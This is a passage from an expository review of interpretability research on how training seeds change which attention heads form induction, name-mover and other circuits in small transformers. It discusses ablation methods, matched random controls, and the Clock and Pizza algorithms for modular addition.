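Singh and colleagues saw some division of labour when they gave each head a perfect attention pattern, so that only copying errors remained. Head 3 made relatively more mistakes with labels 1 and 3, while heads 1 and 5 made almost none on them. Singh and colleagues conclude that they cannot argue convincingly for or against the idea.

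### Forty heads from five seeds

All the results above come from one set of starting weights. Singh and colleagues repeated the main measurements with five, which gave them 40 second-layer heads. They compared each head's induction strength with two other quantities:

- its accuracy when it was the only second-layer head left in the trained model;
- its learning time, meaning the number of sequences a model with only that head needed before its loss fell below $0.4\log 2$, or about 0.28.

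Heads with higher induction strength were clearly more accurate on their own. This supports using it to identify the heads that perform induction, but strength and accuracy were both measured in the finished model, so they don't show how the heads came to perform that role.

Learning time is more directly relevant to which head takes the role, because it measures how well a head's starting weights suit the task. Heads that learned faster on their own tended to become stronger in the full model, but the relationship was looser. The 40 points are not independent, since heads in the same run share a first layer. A more direct test would be to count how often the fastest head in a run became its strongest. A random guess would be right one time in eight, so the probability of guessing correctly in all five runs would be 1 in 32,768.

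Changing the order of the training data made little or no difference to the findings. In this setting, the starting weights seem to matter much more than the data order. Ordinary text is far more varied than 78,400 short sequences, so the relative importance of the two could be different in a language model.

Another experiment shows that starting weights can still affect learning after the first layer is trained. Singh and colleagues froze the trained first layers of three runs with different seeds and trained a new second layer on top of each. All three new layers had the same starting weights, taken from one of the seeds. The new layer learned much faster on the first layer from that seed's run, even though all three first layers contained working previous-token heads.

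A likely reason is that the first layer learns to write information in directions that the same network's second layer could already partly read before training. If so, a head's chance of taking the induction role depends on how well its starting weights fit what the first layer writes, and the second-layer weights alone would not be enough to predict which head takes it.

### When induction heads form

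The start of the rise in induction behaviour is easier to predict. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) gave models random token sequences repeated twice and measured how much each head attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one. They took the highest head score at each training snapshot and fitted three straight lines to the resulting curve, for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. The onset is the point where the first two lines meet.

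Across 35 models with between 50 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the number of training steps before the onset followed

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in each training step and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. Multiplying $U$ by $BC$ gives the number of tokens the model has seen. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, and adding the size of the model to the formula did not significantly improve it.

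Most of these models came from a single seed. To check the effect of the seed, Aoyama and colleagues trained two more runs of each of six settings. The table shows the onset that the formula gives for those settings.

| Sequences per step | Tokens per sequence | Onset in steps | Onset in millions of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 16 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 |
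| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 60 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 170 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 |

The onset, measured in training steps, varies twentyfold between these settings, while the three seeds within each setting gave very similar values. Fitting the formula separately to each seed also worked well. However, the snapshots were 10 million tokens apart up to 100 million tokens and 100 million apart after that, so in the setting with the largest batches, runs whose onsets differed by tens of millions of tokens would be hard to tell apart.

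The formula can also be inaccurate for a particular model. The Pythia models were trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, for which the formula predicts an onset at about step 390. Trott found that previous-token heads in Pythia models began to form between steps 512 and 2,000, and an induction head should not form before the previous-token head it depends on. Different definitions of the onset and the small number of early Pythia snapshots may account for the gap.

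The narrow spread in timing fits the idea that the text and the training settings control when the role forms. Seeds with the same onset could still have their induction heads in different places.

Induction heads do not form under all training conditions. None formed when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues also trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When the same token followed only 10 per cent of the time, no induction head formed, however often tokens recurred. They trained only one model for each combination, so it is unclear whether the seed decides the outcome near the boundary where induction heads start to form. When their task had only two labels, Singh and colleagues sometimes saw a different solution, in which a head attended to the wrong label and the model subtracted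 that label from its prediction.

### Runs that take different routes

In some training set-ups, when a model learns a task depends heavily on the seed. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 40 seeds on modular addition, here adding two numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by 113. Models often show grokking on this task, meaning that they fit the training examples early but start to get new examples right only much later. Some of the 40 runs reached this later stage thousands of passes through the data before others.

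To compare the runs, Hu and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to 14 statistics of the weights in each run's snapshots. The model sorts the snapshots into a few states and gives the probability of moving from one state to another. Van der Wal and colleagues later applied the same approach to the PolyPythias.

All 40 runs started in state 1, where they memorised the training examples, and reached a low loss in state 3. The fastest runs went straight from state 1 to state 3. Slower runs passed through state 2, some of them after state 5. The routes differed in how much the overall size of the weights fell after memorisation. It fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the fast route, while the slower routes began with a drop of either 0.59 or 2.08.

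Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and time spent there is associated with slower learning. The share of training a run spent in each state explained 98 per cent of the variation in how long it took to reach 90 per cent accuracy on new examples. Part of this relationship is automatic, because a run that solves the task late has to spend more of its training in the states before the solution. Some runs skipped states that others passed through, which is better evidence that the runs developed differently.

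These differences depend on the model's architecture and training settings. Hu and colleagues added layer normalisation, which keeps the size of the internal vectors under control, and changed the training settings, reporting smaller batches in the text and a lower learning rate in a figure caption. The model then learned about 30 times faster, and all 40 runs followed the same route. Conversely, removing stabilising parts from an image classifier caused runs that had all followed one route to split into a fast and a slow group.

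This may help explain why the language models that Aoyama and colleagues trained agreed so closely, since GPT-2 and Pythia also normalise their internal vectors. The tasks differ too, so the comparison is only suggestive. The number of seeds also matters. If three runs in ten took an unusual route, a study with three seeds would miss it about a third of the time.

The hidden states summarise the weights of the whole network, so heads could still take different roles in two runs that follow the same route. The maps show that the seed can change when and how a model reaches a solution, but they don't show which heads carry it out.

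### The same organisation with different heads

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied both questions in the same four two-layer models that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues had used to compare head types. The models differ in their initial weights and the order of their training batches.

For each head, they measured how changes to its weights affect particular predictions. As in the estimate of the local learning coefficient, they let the weights wander at random near their trained values. If the changes to a head that raise the model's loss overall also make a certain next token less likely, the head supports that prediction. If they make the token more likely, the head works against it. The measure, called susceptibility, is

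$$\chi^{C}_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\bigl[\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\bigr],$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in the overall loss when only head $C$ changes, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on predicting token $y$ after context $x$, and $L$ is the average loss. A negative value means support. With 16 heads, every prediction gets 16 numbers. Wang, Baker and colleagues did this for 260,000 predictions and used UMAP, a method that places items with similar numbers close together, to draw a map for each run at four points in training.

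The finished maps looked very similar across the four seeds, with predictions that continue a repeated sequence along one side and word endings along the opposite side. Each head's loading on this separation measures how strongly, and in which direction, its susceptibility changes from one side to the other. In all four seeds, the previous-token and current-token heads had the largest loadings in the first layer. The second-layer loadings were mostly negative, and the induction heads had the most positive ones. The heads in these roles had different index numbers in different runs. Wang, Baker and colleagues conclude that chance determines which head takes which role, while the architecture and the data partly determine the larger organisation.

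The similarity of the maps is limited evidence about the heads, because the maps can look alike in two runs whose heads divide the work differently. In the run studied most closely, a single direction accounted for 95 per cent of the variation between predictions, and it reflects whether the heads as a whole support or oppose a prediction. The direction that separates repeated sequences accounted for only 2.6 per cent.

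All four finished maps have what Wang, Baker and colleagues call a spacing fin, a group of predictions in which a space or line break follows other spaces. In seed 1, some of these predictions had separated from the main body of the map by step 9,000 and rejoined it by step 17,500. Something similar happened in seed 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4. A researcher with only the first two runs might have concluded that the separation was a necessary stage of development.

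The runs may differ less than the maps suggest. The maps show all four seeds at the same four training steps, but the stages of training begin at slightly different steps in each run, so the maps could have missed a brief separation in seed 3 or 4. UMAP can also exaggerate gaps between groups. Wang, Baker and colleagues checked that the gap in seed 1 remained when they changed UMAP's settings, but they examined the other seeds less closely and do not know what caused the difference between runs.

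It is also unclear which heads are responsible for the spacing fin. Wang, Baker and colleagues suggest that many heads may share the ability to count spaces, but they have not determined how it works. A seed comparison that looks for one matching head in each run could miss a function like this even if every run has learned it.

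## Ablation tests: which heads a task depends on in each seed

Heads with the same attention pattern can appear in every run but matter to the task in only some of them. Ablating the heads of each retrained model shows which ones the task depends on in that run, including heads whose role nobody has described.

The drop in performance after ablating a head doesn't show what the head does. In the single-author preprint *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on predicting the token that had followed the current one earlier in a random sequence. Removing the three heads that behaved most like induction heads cut accuracy from 4.05 to 0.25 per cent. Removing eight previous-token heads instead cut it to zero, because the induction heads depend on them. Ablation identifies both groups as part of the circuit, but telling them apart requires looking at their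 attention patterns.

### Removing one head and nothing else

When ablating a head in GPT-2, it is easy to zero the wrong numbers. The code places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side in one vector, then multiplies that vector by a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Each head has its own block of numbers only before the multiplication, because the matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads into every number.

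Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed a block after the multiplication, and compared it with the correct method on GPT-2 small. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects under the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A seed study with this mistake would find a different, meaningless set of heads in every run, which would make it seem that the seed determines which heads the task depends on.

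Huang scored ablations by the log probability that the model gave to the right answer, because accuracy can miss the harm they do. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. It got 99.5 per cent of the copying questions right, but removing a head could greatly reduce the probability of the right word without changing the model's first choice. Log probability can change in both cases.

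Setting a head's output to zero also gives the later layers an input they never received in training, which may cause part of any drop. Using the head's average output instead reduces this problem, but Huang did not try it.

### Matched random controls

Removing almost any part of a model does some harm, so to show that a task depends on particular heads, a researcher needs to know how much harm removing other heads would do. A matched random control removes the same number of heads, drawn at random from the same layers and excluding the heads under test. The layers are matched because some affect the model's overall performance much more than others.

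Huang picked the five heads whose removal did most damage on 100 copying questions, then measured the damage on 100 new ones. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which means that its probability fell by about a third. For random heads from the whole model the average was 0.029, a fall of about 3 per cent, and for random heads from the same layers it was 0.051. Huang drew 1,000 control sets of each kind and calculated

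$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1},$$

where $B$ is the number of control sets and $k$ is how many of them did at least as much damage as the chosen heads. None did, so $p$ is 1/1001, or about 0.001.

Three of the five heads are in GPT-2's first layer, where induction heads cannot work. The copying task depends on them, but they may do something more general. Huang checked this by comparing how much ablating the five heads hurt copying and arithmetic. It hurt copying more, but ablating random heads produced a difference at least as large in about 8 per cent of draws. In a larger rerun, that figure rose to 27 per cent.

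Controls can also overturn conclusions drawn from attention patterns. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) examined a model of gene activity rather than text. It ranked the model's heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes, and found that ablating the top heads had less effect than ablating 20 random heads.

A single random draw is not enough for a control. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, one of Xu's control sets raised accuracy from 4 to 36 per cent, but eight further draws averaged 8 per cent and ranged from under 1 to 28 per cent. Xu could not find a consistent reason, and recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or surprising effect. Most of the controls in the preprint are single draws.

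### A planted task in six seeds

For the seed experiment, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter transformer six times on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The model has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 heads each. Xu added a small memory task to the training text, in which the model reads a secret code, then other text, and then has to produce the code. The code is always one of 512 single-token words. All six runs learned the task.

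To find the heads involved, Xu looked for heads whose output came to depend on the code word. For each head, the outputs at the position of the question form a table with 2,000 rows, one per test example, and 32 columns. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of this table measure how far the rows spread along each of up to 32 independent directions. The participation ratio turns them into an effective number of directions:

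$$p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr).$$

If a head writes along the same direction whatever the code word is, one share is 1 and the ratio is 1. If two directions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is about 1.4. If all 32 directions have equal shares, it is 32.

In seed 42, four heads in layer 0 had ratios of about 2 at step 400 and more than 20 by about step 900. Xu scored each head by its spread, the highest ratio minus the lowest while the model was learning the task. The four heads had spreads of 20 to 23, the next highest was 12, and all the others were below 10. Calculating the spread doesn't require the answers to the questions, but it does require the task, because it uses each head's output at the point where the code word is due.

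The same calculation picked out different heads in every seed.

| Seed | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 3, 6, 14, 15 | – | – | – |
| 271 | – | – | 1, 10 | 9, 15 |
| 149 | – | – | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 13 |
| 256 | – | 10 | 2, 4 | 6, 13 |
| 123 | – | 5 | 5, 11 | 2, 4, 13 |
| 314 | – | 7, 14, 15 | – | 0, 5 |

In five of the six runs, the selected heads are in the last three layers. In seed 42 they are in the first layer, so anyone who had trained only that seed would have concluded that first-layer heads perform this task.

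The picks are less certain in seeds 271 and 149, where the picked heads had spreads of only 9 to 11. Xu puts the limit for unpicked heads at 14, so some unpicked heads may have scored higher. Xu also describes the settings of the six runs as identical but mentions one optimiser setting ($\beta_2=0.95$) only for seed 42. If the other runs used another value, the seed might not be why seed 42 is different.

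For seed 42, the ablation results are clear. The table shows the effect of removing heads from layer 0 at step 4,000.

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the planted task | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| 3 | 0.831 | 1.712 |
| 6 | 0.807 | 1.740 |
| 14 | 0.772 | 1.715 |
| 15 | 0.596 | 1.725 |
| 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| 0, 1, 5 and 7 (control) | 0.847 | 1.802 |
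| A random set (control) | 0.831 | 1.754 |
| All 16 | 0.129 | 3.963 |

Removing the four heads lowered accuracy by 0.69, while removing either control set did not noticeably lower it. The four heads also directed 14 to 27 per cent of their attention to the place where the code word first appeared, while no other head in the layer directed more than about 6 per cent there. The participation ratio, the attention pattern and the ablation all point to the same heads.

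The losses from removing each of the four heads alone add up to 0.37, only about half the loss from removing all four together. When one head is removed, the others seem to partly compensate. Tests that remove one head at a time, such as the one Bali and colleagues used to relate a head's importance to its stability, will therefore underestimate the importance of heads that back each other up.

Xu also concludes that the other 12 heads contribute almost nothing to the task, since removing all 16 lowers accuracy only slightly more than removing the four. But removing the four had already caused most of the possible drop, so accuracy could not fall much further. Removing the 12 and keeping the four would be a better test.

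### Do two seeds share the same heads?

Xu then removed the heads numbered 3, 6, 14 and 15 in layer 0 from the seed 271 model, at step 2,000.

| Heads removed from seed 271 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.526 |
| Its own picks, in layers 6 and 7 | 0.273 |
| Heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of layer 0 | 0.251 |
| Random heads from layers 6 and 7 | 0.518 |

In seed 271, ablating the heads with the same numbers as those selected in seed 42 did slightly more damage than ablating the heads selected in seed 271 itself. Xu takes this to mean that both runs use the same four first-layer heads and that seed 271 also uses heads in late layers.

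Head numbers are arbitrary, so two runs that each used four heads in layer 0 would have the same four numbers only once in 1,820 cases. The picks in the late layers are consistent with arbitrary numbering. Across all pairs of the five seeds other than 42, the same layer and head number comes up five times, compared with an expected 5.1 if the numbers within each layer were random.

A simpler explanation is that removing any four layer-0 heads might hurt this model, because all the later layers build on what layer 0 writes. Xu's random heads for seed 271 came only from layers 6 and 7, so they are a fair comparison for Xu's own picks but not for heads in layer 0. In seed 42, removing four other layer-0 heads did not harm the planted task, but seed 271 learned the task differently and may need heads that seed 42 does not. Testing a few dozen random sets of four layer-0 heads in seed 271 would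 settle the question with little compute.

The preprint also reports the cross-seed test inconsistently. One figure's caption says that removing one seed's heads from another seed's model has no effect, but the table shows a loss of 0.28. The caption and table also disagree on seed 42's accuracy at step 4,000, which ablation lowers from about 0.96 to 0.20 in the caption and from 0.843 to 0.151 in the table. Either pair of values supports the conclusion about seed 42.

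The reverse comparison is sounder. Removing all 32 heads in the last two layers of seed 42 lowered its accuracy only from 0.995 to 0.941 at step 10,000. In seed 271, removing four heads from those layers halved accuracy, while removing a random set of heads from the same layers had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the two runs rely on heads at different depths. However, seed 271 still got only about half of the questions right when Xu tested it, and its circuit may not have been final.

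Xu suggests that seed 271's broader circuit performs better on a harder version of the task, with longer gaps and distracting tokens, where it scores 0.66 against 0.33 for seed 42. But seed 42 scored 0.939 on this version at step 800 and 0.221 at step 4,000, so the result depends heavily on when in training the seeds are compared. Two seeds are also too few to establish a link between a broader circuit and better performance.

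For the remaining four seeds, Xu reports that removing the selected heads nearly destroyed performance and that the controls had little effect, but gives no tables. The figures for seed 271 don't fit that description well, because the model kept about half of its accuracy. The late-layer heads selected in those four seeds are therefore plausible candidates, but the evidence for them is much weaker than for seed 42.

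### Training data that fit two rules

All of Xu's runs had to learn the same rule, which was to repeat the code word. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on data that fit two rules, so that different seeds could learn different rules. Each input is a string of brackets, which the model must accept or reject. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from the left. The string "(())" passes both rules, "(()" fails both, and "())(" passes only the counting rule.

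The training data contained only strings on which the rules agree. To see which rule a model had learned, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 strings with equal counts but faulty nesting. A model that follows the nesting rule rejects them all and scores 100 per cent, and a model that only counts scores 0.

Li and colleagues trained 270 models with one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer and three levels of weight decay. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 runs, covering five sets of initial weights and three data orders. All models reached at least 99 per cent on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, 66 models scored exactly 0 and 28 scored at least 90 per cent. Changing only the initial weights or only the data order could shift the score by more than 90 points, and the two sources of randomness had similar effects.

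Twelve of the one-layer models followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They did not do this on familiar strings, where they would have wrongly accepted half of the negative examples. All 12 were trained without weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they trained on.

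To predict which rule a run would follow, they looked at where each head attended from the end-of-string token. Two types of head distinguished violations, the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, from other positions. The table shows how each type would attend to "())(" in the ideal case.

| Position | Bracket | Opening minus closing so far | Violation-detecting head | Sign-matching head |
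|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | low | high |
| 2 | ) | 0 | low | high |
| 3 | ) | −1 | high | low |
| 4 | ( | 0 | low | high |

A violation-detecting head always attends more to violations, while a sign-matching head attends to positions of the same kind as the last position, which is not a violation here. Li and colleagues accepted a head if some threshold on its attention separated the two kinds of position in at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both. No first-layer head qualified, and no one-layer model learned the nesting rule.

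Models that had such a head on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. This also held among models of the same depth and weight decay, where most of the remaining difference comes from the seed. Wherever such a group included both high and low scores, the median score of models without such a head was no higher than the bottom-quartile score of models with one. The groups are small, though, and the first version of the study lists a significant difference within only one of them, the three-layer models with a weight decay of 0.001. The other significant results pool several groups.

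Li and colleagues then made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Models with violation-detecting heads did worse on the unfamiliar strings, which is consistent with their using those heads to apply the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads did better. The presence of these heads indicated that a run had learned the nesting rule, but the heads interfered with applying it. Flattening one head at a time gave the same result with smaller effects, and so did substituting average attention.

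That result depends on labelling the heads by their attention on unfamiliar strings. About a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings detected violations on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues sorted models by their heads' behaviour on familiar strings, flattening the attention tended to lower the score on unfamiliar strings for both types. Researchers comparing seeds could therefore misjudge what the same head does in different runs if they label heads on one set of inputs and ablate them on another.

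Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 points on average. The effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar inputs and fail on others. They conclude that an ablation with little effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

The correlation may be weak partly because the score was accuracy. The models were nearly perfect on familiar strings, so an ablation could make them much less certain without changing many answers, as in Huang's copying task. Measuring the probability of the right answer would show whether ablation has effects on familiar strings that don't change the answers.

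In a second experiment, 79 language models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this example right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, which is the grammatical rule. The two rules give different answers for "The dogs that can wait do bark", because the first auxiliary is in the inner clause. Models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary usually followed the grammatical rule on such sentences, but ablating those heads left the models' behaviour essentially unchanged.

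These experiments use small models and artificial tasks, and Li and colleagues expect individual heads and random variation to matter less in larger models. In this setting, a head that appears in only some seeds can help predict how a run will behave, even when the run doesn't depend on that head.

### When heads change jobs within one run

Different heads can also do the same work at different times in a single run. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through the 154 training snapshots of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). One task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

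In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover head, which copies the right name to the output, after about 4 billion tokens (roughly step 2,000). It suddenly stopped doing this at about 30 billion tokens (near step 14,000). Successor heads help predict the next item in a sequence, such as the days of the week. Late in training, the main successor head, in layer 5, lost its role while a head in layer 11 took on more of the same work. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable.

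Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. They found that in the final model, some heads find the repeated name, others use this to steer the name-mover heads away from it, and the name-mover heads copy the remaining name. Another group lowers the probability of the repeated name. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the relevant heads by the effect of ablating every head that could have contributed to that step. Once the circuit had formed, this ratio stayed fairly steady, above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer and generally above 50 per cent for the rest, so other heads could still account for up to about half of the effect at some steps.

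All the snapshots of a given size come from one training run, so this experiment doesn't compare seeds. The snapshots share their starting weights, and each one develops from the last. Head 6 of layer 4 is therefore the same head in any two of them, which is why Tigges and colleagues could follow it by number. Their results show that a model can replace heads and keep its algorithm, but not that different starting weights would lead to the same algorithm. They also found similar circuits in models of different sizes, which do have different starting weights. But that comparison changes size as well as starting weights, and the circuits differed in some ways. For example, the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model lacked the heads that detect repeated tokens, which others had.

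If the successor role can move from layer 5 to layer 11 within one run, two models trained from different seeds could seem to differ at one training step and match at a later one. Applying the same measurements to the ten PolyPythia runs at 160 million parameters would show whether the algorithm recurs across seeds. Testing several steps in each run would separate differences between seeds from differences in timing.

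## Modular addition: one task, several algorithms

Tigges and colleagues followed an algorithm through training while its heads changed, but they could only estimate how much each step contributed. On a simpler task, researchers can write down a formula for what the whole trained model computes and check whether it also fits a retrained model. The task they have studied most closely in this way is modular addition, in which the model reads two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and $p-1$, and has to give the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. If $p$ is 7, for example, the answer to 2 + 6 is 1. If $p$ is 59, as in most of the experiments below, there are only 3,481 possible questions, so researchers can test a model on all of them. Hu and colleagues' 40 runs learned this task at very different speeds, but that doesn't show whether they learned the same solution.

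### Numbers as points on a circle

A transformer first turns each input number into a vector, called its embedding, which it learns during training. In many trained models, two directions in these vectors place the numbers evenly around a circle. The number $a$ sits at

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

The whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. For $p=7$ and $k=1$, the numbers sit in their usual order, about 51 degrees apart. For $k=2$, adding 1 moves about 103 degrees round the circle, so the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. A circle suits this task because counting past $p-1$ leads back to 0. If $p$ is odd, there are $(p-1)/2$ different frequencies, and a model can store several circles in different directions of its embeddings.

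### The Clock

Suppose a model has one circle and has to add $a$ and $b$. The most direct method is to add their angles, as on a clock face. Nanda and colleagues had found this algorithm in small transformers earlier in 2023. It uses two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

The result is the point on the circle that belongs to the answer. To score a candidate answer $c$, the model multiplies the coordinates of this point by those of $c$ and adds the products:

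$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc=\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. The hard step for a network is multiplying part of $a$'s vector by part of $b$'s. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the tokens and multiply the vectors that a head copies.

### The Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a second algorithm, which starts by averaging the two embeddings. The midpoint between two points on a circle is

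$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint's direction depends on half the angle of $a+b$, so pairs with the same answer can end up on opposite sides of the circle's centre. With $p=7$ and $k=1$, for example, 0 + 1 and 4 + 4 both give 1, but the midpoint of 0 and 1 lies at 26 degrees and the midpoint of 4 and 4 at 206 degrees. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is how the algorithm got its name.

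Taking absolute values removes the difference between opposite sides. Let $x$ and $y$ be the coordinates of the midpoint and $t=w(a+b)/2$. Then

$$|x|-|y|=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\bigl(|\cos t|-|\sin t|\bigr)\approx\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b).$$

The last step works because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ never differs from $\cos 2t$ by more than about 0.17. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Comparing the result with each candidate $c$, as in the Clock, gives

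$$Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

This algorithm doesn't need to multiply its inputs. It uses absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute. A ReLU neuron keeps positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, so the outputs of two neurons, one given $x$ and the other $-x$, add up to $|x|$. The drawback is the extra factor, which shrinks all the scores when $a$ and $b$ lie almost opposite each other on the circle.

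### Why one circle is not enough

With $p=7$, $a=2$ and $b=6$, the right answer is 1. On the circle with $k=1$, the two numbers are 154 degrees apart, and the extra factor is $|\cos(4\pi/7)|$, or about 0.22. On the circle with $k=2$, they are neighbours and the factor is about 0.90. The table shows the resulting scores.

| Candidate answer | Clock, $k=1$ | Pizza, $k=1$ | Pizza, $k=2$ | Pizza, both circles added |
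|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.81 | −0.86 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | −0.20 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

With only the first circle, the Pizza algorithm ranks the right answer first by a margin of just 0.08, so a small error elsewhere in the network could change the result. With both circles, the margin is 0.76. The problem is worse for $p=59$, because on any single circle the factor falls to 0.027 for some pairs. Pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually further from opposite on another, so a Pizza model needs several frequencies.

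The Clock also benefits from using several frequencies, but for a different reason. At $p=59$ and $k=1$, neighbouring answers are only 6 degrees apart, so the right answer scores less than 0.01 higher than its neighbours.

### Two models and two formulas

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads to compute $a + b$ modulo 59. Each model trained on 80 per cent of the 3,481 possible questions, and the researchers kept only the runs that answered all the rest correctly, which most did. Model B had ordinary attention. In Model A, every head gave both tokens the same fixed weight, so the heads could only add up information from $a$ and $b$.

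The two models gave the right answers in different ways. When Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A's embeddings to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely on questions with certain values of $a-b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent. Model B got every question right with three circles, and with one, its errors did not depend on $a-b$.

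They also compared the formulas with Model A's scores for every question and candidate answer, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The Clock formula fits a Pizza model fairly well because the two formulas share the factor $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so a fit of 75 per cent is weak evidence for either algorithm.

Model A had three other circles with twice the frequencies of its main ones. Numbers opposite each other on a circle coincide or nearly coincide when the frequency doubles, so these circles could compensate where the main ones fail on such pairs, as $k=2$ does in the example. By the end of training, though, removing them lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles form early to compensate for these failures and that weight decay later makes them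 unimportant.

### Measuring which algorithm a run has learned

Zhong and colleagues needed automatic tests to sort a large number of runs. Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to $a$'s embedding affects a score in the same way as the same change to $b$'s:

$$s=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\mathrm{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right).$$

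Here $S$ is a random set of 100 combinations of inputs and candidate answers, and sim is the cosine similarity. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two effects are identical and $s$ is 1. For the Clock formula, the similarity is $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages to zero over all pairs. Model A scored 0.99 and Model B scored 0.33, which is well below the Pizza value but still above the zero expected of an ideal Clock.

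Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the right answer depends on $a-b$. If $L_{i,j}$ is the score that the model gives the right answer to $i+j$, then

$$q=\frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d}\mathrm{std}_i\,(L_{i,\,i+d})}{\mathrm{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})}.$$

$q$ is the average spread in the right answer's score among questions with the same difference $d$, divided by the spread among all questions. In a Pizza model, questions with the same difference have nearly the same score, so $q$ is close to 0. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. An ideal Clock would give every right answer the same score, so both spreads would be zero and $q$ would be undefined. The high values of real Clock models therefore come from their imperfections, which in Model B varied with $a+b$.

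The line between the algorithms is also somewhat arbitrary. Zhong and colleagues describe values of $q$ up to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza, but use 0.6 as the cut-off on their map.

### The map of outcomes

To move gradually between the two designs, they introduced an attention rate $\alpha$ and set each head's attention pattern to $\alpha$ times its ordinary pattern plus $1-\alpha$ times the constant one, so $\alpha=0$ gives Model A and $\alpha=1$ gives Model B. They then trained many one-layer transformers with random values of $\alpha$ and random widths (the length of the model's internal vectors) between 32 and 512.

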